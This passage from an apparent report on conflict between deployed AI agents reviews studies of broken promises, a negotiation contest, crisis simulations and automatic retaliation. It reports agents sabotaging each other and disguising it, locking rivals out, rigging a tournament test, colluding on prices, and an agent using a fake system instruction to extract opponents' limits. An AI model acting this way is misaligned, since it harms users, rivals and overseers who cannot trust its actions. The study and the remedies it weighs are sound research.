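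In the server game, a mistake by either agent hurts the leader more than the follower. A leader that binds itself to Yield gets 1 instead of 4, because the follower replies with Insist. A follower that Insists when the leader is bound to Insist lowers its own payoff by 1 and the leader's by 4. The leader's principal therefore has the stronger reason to test how followers behave, even though it doesn't control them.

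### Promises that the software can't keep

Before counting a broken promise as a choice, an evaluator should check that the agent could have kept it. Tang and colleagues found that small models often promised reminders they had no means of sending. With a scheduling tool, the overall failure rate of the four small models fell from 45.9% to 14.8%. But in 7.6% of the cases where a promise required calling the tool, the model made the promise and never called it. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the frontier model in the study, the figure was 1.2%.

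They also tried three fixes. This table shows the change in the small models' failure rate, in percentage points:

| Fix | No tools | With a scheduler | Extra refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

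Rewriting the reply works best, but it only prevents a false claim. If an agent tells a rival "I have locked in Insist" without calling the tool that locks it in, the agent is still uncommitted after the message is corrected.

The automatic checker sometimes counted honest replies as failures. Tang and colleagues compared its results with 400 human labels and, after allowing for every such error they found, still put the failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more. Evaluators of bargaining agents could avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing each announcement with the log of tool calls.

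### What happened to ruthless negotiators

Refusing to deal is the simplest defence against a demanding opponent, and language models used it in a large negotiation competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had every agent negotiate with every other. The 2025 version analysed about 120,000 negotiations, with instructions from 253 participants. All its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In the final round, they bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The version published in PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to a press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

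The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warmer agents reached agreement more often but claimed less of the value in each deal than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could create value by trading concessions, warmer agents still earned more overall because they made more deals.

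A hard bargainer thus gets better terms but fewer deals. If it earns 60 per deal and reaches a deal in half of its negotiations, it averages 30 per negotiation. An agent that earns 40 per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations averages 36.

One entrant, called "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. Another, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport to extract as much value as it could, and did well at both. The competition shows that agents lose by driving the other side away, not that they have to be generous to succeed.

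Like the students who punished an extortionate program, the agents that walked away made ruthlessness unprofitable. But the standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away, and GPT-4o-mini might have done so less often without the reminder. The ruthless agent also couldn't bind itself to its demands, and binding demands would have been harder to resist. An evaluator can test both points by removing the reminder in some runs and making the demands binding in others.

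The competition also exposed a weakness that people don't share. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and assuring them that it wouldn't see the answers. Some opponents complied, and Inject+Voss did especially well at claiming value. A secret spending limit doesn't protect an agent that reveals it on request, so a test of commitments should include at least one opponent that tries to extract the limit this way.

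### How far to trust the results

The games specify every payoff exactly, so an evaluator can calculate the best reply, but they leave out most of what makes real promises matter. The models had no customers to lose, no contracts to honour and at most ten rounds to build a reputation. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates they report as estimates for deployed systems.

Both promise studies told the models that they were in a strategic game and should maximise their payout. A model that breaks its word under those instructions might keep it if its principal had asked for honesty. The evaluator should therefore use the instructions that the agent will have in deployment, and test it with and without a line about keeping promises to see how much that line changes its behaviour. Telling all the models whether announcements are binding may also remove misunderstandings between them,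 but Shi and colleagues leave this to future work.

A model can also recognise a test, especially when the prompt describes a famous game. Duclaux and colleagues' proof implies that good behaviour in a test reveals little if the agent can tell the test from the real encounter. An evaluator can run the same conflict twice, once as a game with a payoff table and once as ordinary work with a real booking tool, a deadline and a rival's message. If the results differ, the version that looks like work is the better guide to real behaviour, although a capable model may recognise that as a test too.

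Finally, these results go out of date quickly. In Tang and colleagues' study, small models failed about ten times as often as a frontier model tested in the same year. The negotiation competition used a model that was small even at the time, and *PieArena* now claims that its negotiation agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. A principal should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It should also do so when a frequent counterpart changes its model, because the mixed groups show that an agent's results depend on which agents it meets.

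Repeating the experiment is cheap. *When Agents Lie* used about 504,000 model calls and cost roughly $1,685. At its average price per call for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of its three models, the 1,600 runs proposed above, at two calls each, would cost about $20.

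## Containing escalation between deployed agents

Agents can also harm each other when neither has demanded anything. In escalation, unlike extortion, each agent responds to the other's last move, often a little more forcefully, and there may be no demand that either could accept to end the conflict. A refused threat can lead to escalation, but a remedy for extortion may not stop it. For example, if two agents each see the other as the attacker, a policy of never giving in keeps the fight going.

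A small misjudgement is enough to start escalation. Suppose each agent tries to return exactly the harm it has suffered but overestimates that harm by 20%. Each reply is then 1.2 times as large as the previous one, so an initial harm of 1 grows to more than 10 after 13 replies. If the agents reply once a minute, this takes about 13 minutes.

One principal can stop the escalation without the other's help. If its agent returns only 0.8 times the harm it suffers, while the other agent still returns 1.2 times, each pair of replies multiplies the harm by 0.96 and the exchange slowly dies out. However, the more restrained agent suffers more harm than it inflicts. If it struck first with a harm of 1, it eventually inflicts 25 in total and suffers 30.

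### Three agents and one codebase

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) led to a fight between agents that had no reason to threaten anyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked three copies of the same model to convert a program's server code from Python, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies worked from separate machines on the same code, which was stored on a fourth. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

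Each instruction was harmless on its own, but the agents could fulfil only one of the three. All the tested models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged one another more aggressively over time. Some agents automated the sabotage or disguised it as another agent's work.

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
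|---|---|
| Force | One agent removed the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

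The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended and leaves out any harm done before then. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and joined a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly. Anyone who repeats the test should record lockouts and damage as well as how each run ends.

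Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left each other messages in files and in their notes on code changes, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. A platform could tell each agent at the start who else is working on the code and what they have been asked to do. That might prevent the fight, but the experiment didn't compare runs with and without such a notice.

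In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each agent's programming language and let the winner keep the codebase. The losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and it won.

The agents created their own commitment device, the tournament, and it ended the sabotage. But the agent that proposed the test had a chance to choose who would benefit, as a leader does. The tournament also relied on the losers keeping their word, which many models don't do reliably in games. A principal may prefer that its agent lose a tournament rather than damage a codebase, but it may also want the agent to ask before agreeing to be bound by the result.

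All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier. Anthropic found that copies often make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. Agents running different models might be worse at predicting what the others would accept.

Similar agents can also escalate without hostility. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, but together they made the system almost useless by flooding it with automated requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

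The same report tested whether putting one agent in charge improves joint work. Groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game under one of three prompts, one of which named an agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were all poor. But these agents shared a goal, so the chief had no incompatible instructions to settle, and the test doesn't show whether a chief could stop a conflict between agents.

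### What crisis simulations have found

Researchers have also studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of rival countries. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents based on the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and then saw what the others had done. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

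All five models the researchers tested escalated at first, even when the simulation began without an invasion or cyberattack. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Every model also built up its military, although disarmament was available and brought some benefits. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training and used them in about 7% of its actions.

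Even the neutral scenario had some tension, because some countries' goals conflicted. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and warn that the prompts probably influenced the results. The models they tested are several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight of them were concessions. No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the violence.

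Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats as well as strikes. The rate fell to 18% when the action was tactical nuclear use or something more severe.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that side knew the change was accidental. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, an accident escalated a less extreme choice to all-out war, though the model had already chosen something close to it.

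Payne also reports that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict. This claim rests on one self-play game per model, and the results differed. Two Claude agents with high credibility ratings took their first nuclear action on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two GPT-5.2 agents with equally high ratings played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The Gemini agents had low ratings and took nuclear action on the first turn. Differences between the models could explain all of these results.

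Deadlines had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models in scenarios without a deadline, but won 75% of its games in scenarios with one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which ends at 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated some of these influences in a simpler game. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. Mutual restraint is better for both than mutual attack. The study used four models and ran 80 games under each set of conditions. The last column below is calculated from the study's counts of attackers:

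| Conditions | Games ending in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents, ten periods announced | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 26% |

Adding a third agent would make wars more common even if no agent behaved differently, because one more agent could attack. But each agent was also more likely to attack in games with three agents. Claude Sonnet, which never went to war in the two-agent game of unknown length, did so in 30% of the three-agent games.

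The effect of messages is harder to explain. According to the game's description, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, but nearly all the wars, with or without messages, began in the first. The agents therefore mostly chose peace before they had read anything. They may have done so because they knew they would be able to talk, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made them more cooperative.

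Letting agents talk to each other can also hurt outsiders. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, agents given a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A platform that opens a channel to prevent conflict should therefore keep a record that someone else can read.

Chupilkin's games ended at the first attack, so they show how often agents strike first but not how a conflict escalates afterward. None of these experiments compares different orders of commitment, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a leader-follower order reduces escalation. In the three crisis studies, the agents choose simultaneously, and the agents in the codebase could act at any time. Payne lists first-mover advantage among his side questions, but his game has no leader that commits while a follower watches.

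The codebase conflict could be adapted to test this. In one version, the host would set no priority among the agents. In another, it would tell all three whose instruction had priority, and in a third it would also block the other two from changing the code. If sabotage falls when the host only announces the priority, the agents respect a priority they know about. If it falls only when the host also blocks access, the reduction comes from enforcement.

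### Automatic retaliation and false alarms

An agent can commit to retaliation by setting up a program that strikes back without further instructions. The best-known example is a Soviet nuclear system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe it, the system worked in steps:

1. Someone switched it on.
2. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
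3. If it found them, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, but newer ones suggest a person still had to approve the launch. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, said it was also meant to prevent hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. A commitment to retaliate can therefore reduce the pressure to strike early.

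IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* notes that Perimeter has been an open secret since 1993. Before then, it could deter only those who had found out about it, but it could still reassure the Soviet leadership.

Such a system may respond to an attack that never happened. RAND, an American research institute, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear conflict. In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came.

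Suppose two software agents are each bound to retaliate automatically, and each has a 1% chance per day of wrongly detecting an attack. Any false alarm starts a clash. If the alarms are independent, the chance that neither agent has one in 100 days is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of a clash is about 87%. If a cancellation step catches nine false alarms in ten, each agent's daily risk falls to 0.1% and the chance of a clash to about 18%.

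The same calculation shows the effect of having more agents or keeping the commitment active for less time:

| Arrangement | Chance of a clash, no cancellation | Chance of a clash, with cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, active for 100 days | 87% | 18% |
| Two agents, active for 10 days | 18% | 2% |
| Ten agents, active for 100 days | Over 99.9% | 63% |

These figures are illustrative, and a real cancellation step may work less well. A step that relies on the same faulty data as the alarm will repeat the mistake, so whoever checks the alarm needs a separate source of evidence.

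### Why a threat that can be cancelled deters less

The cancellation step can also stop retaliation against a real attack. Suppose an attacker gains 3 by attacking and loses 10 if the other side retaliates. The attacker is deterred only if the chance of retaliation is above 30%. If the step cancels nine in ten alarms, whether real or false, the chance of retaliation is 10% and the attacker expects to gain. If it cancels nine in ten false alarms but only one in ten real ones, the chance is 90% and the attacker is still deterred.

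A step that allows retaliation to be cancelled has to distinguish false alarms from real attacks. A principal that is free to cancel will often do so to avoid the losses that retaliating would bring, and the attacker can expect this. To preserve the threat, the principal could give the power to cancel to someone who wouldn't bear those losses, or allow cancellation only when there is evidence that no attack took place.

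There is some evidence that people find automated threats more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three studies, one with British members of parliament and two with the British public, that asked respondents to imagine Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help Estonia. All three found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if Russia had automated it, but the results were somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public, but not members of parliament, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. The respondents were people judging a hypothetical crisis, so AI agents might react differently.

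Whether cancellation is worthwhile depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose automatic retaliation deters every deliberate attack. With a 1% daily false-alarm rate, the cancellation step reduces the total risk of a clash unless the weaker threat raises the chance of a deliberate attack within 100 days to about 84%. With a 0.01% rate, the break-even point is about 1.8%. Cancellation is therefore most useful for agents that often misread each other, as the agents in the codebase did.

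### Choosing among the remedies

When agents have conflicting instructions, the most direct remedy is a common superior or arbiter that can see all the instructions and decide which one applies. In the codebase case, the program's owner could have filled this role. Between companies, the arbiter would usually be the host, which can also enforce its decision by controlling access. Agents that are already fighting may not obey a superior whose authority comes only from a prompt.

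A pause gives the arbiter time to act. If each reply does 1.2 times as much harm as the one before, stopping the exchange after five replies limits the largest to about 2.5 times the initial harm. But an agent that knows when the pause will begin has a reason to seize what it can beforehand, because whoever holds the disputed resource when the pause starts benefits from the delay. The host should therefore start the pause without warning and restore the state from before the fight.

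The host can also limit which commitments agents may make. It could let an agent commit to withdrawing its own cooperation but forbid it to commit to automatic harm. This would allow some useful promises that a ban on all conditional commitments would rule out. If some retaliation is necessary, capping its size reduces the harm from mistakes. For example, a loss of 4 can deter an attacker that would gain 3, even if one in ten retaliations against real attacks is cancelled, because the expected loss is still 3.6. A false alarm would then do less than half as much damage as it would if retaliation caused a loss of 10.

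Technical permissions limit escalation more reliably than instructions do. Some of the agents in the codebase could lock the others out because they had administrator rights. Without those rights, they could still have overwritten each other's work, but none could have won by removing the others' access.

Limits work better if they also remove the reason to strike quickly. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. This vulnerability is easier to reduce for software agents. If the host keeps backups that no agent can alter, an agent can wait to check an alarm and still recover its work if the attack is real.

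Human approval can serve as the cancellation step, but only if it comes fast enough. A person who checks once a day would have missed most of the conflicts that Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. The agent should therefore wait for an answer before acting, since a supervisor who hasn't replied may simply be asleep. Perimeter did the opposite and passed on launch authority when the communications link went dead, which made sense for a country whose leaders might have been killed.

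People also approve requests less carefully as the number of requests grows. A thousand agents, each with a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day, would produce about ten a day. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on an agent's advice may carry it out with little thought, which would in practice leave the agent in charge. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

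Expiry dates shorten the time during which a false alarm can do damage. Keeping the two agents' commitments active for 10 days instead of 100 lowers the risk about as much as the cancellation step does. By most accounts, Perimeter was also normally off and meant for use only in a crisis, although people and machines are most likely to misread a signal during a crisis.

An opponent that knows when a commitment expires can wait until then and attack. Every game with an announced end finished in war, which gives some reason for concern, but these games tested the end of the whole interaction, not the end of a commitment. A principal could reduce this risk by having a short commitment renew automatically unless someone stops it, without telling the other side when the renewals will end.
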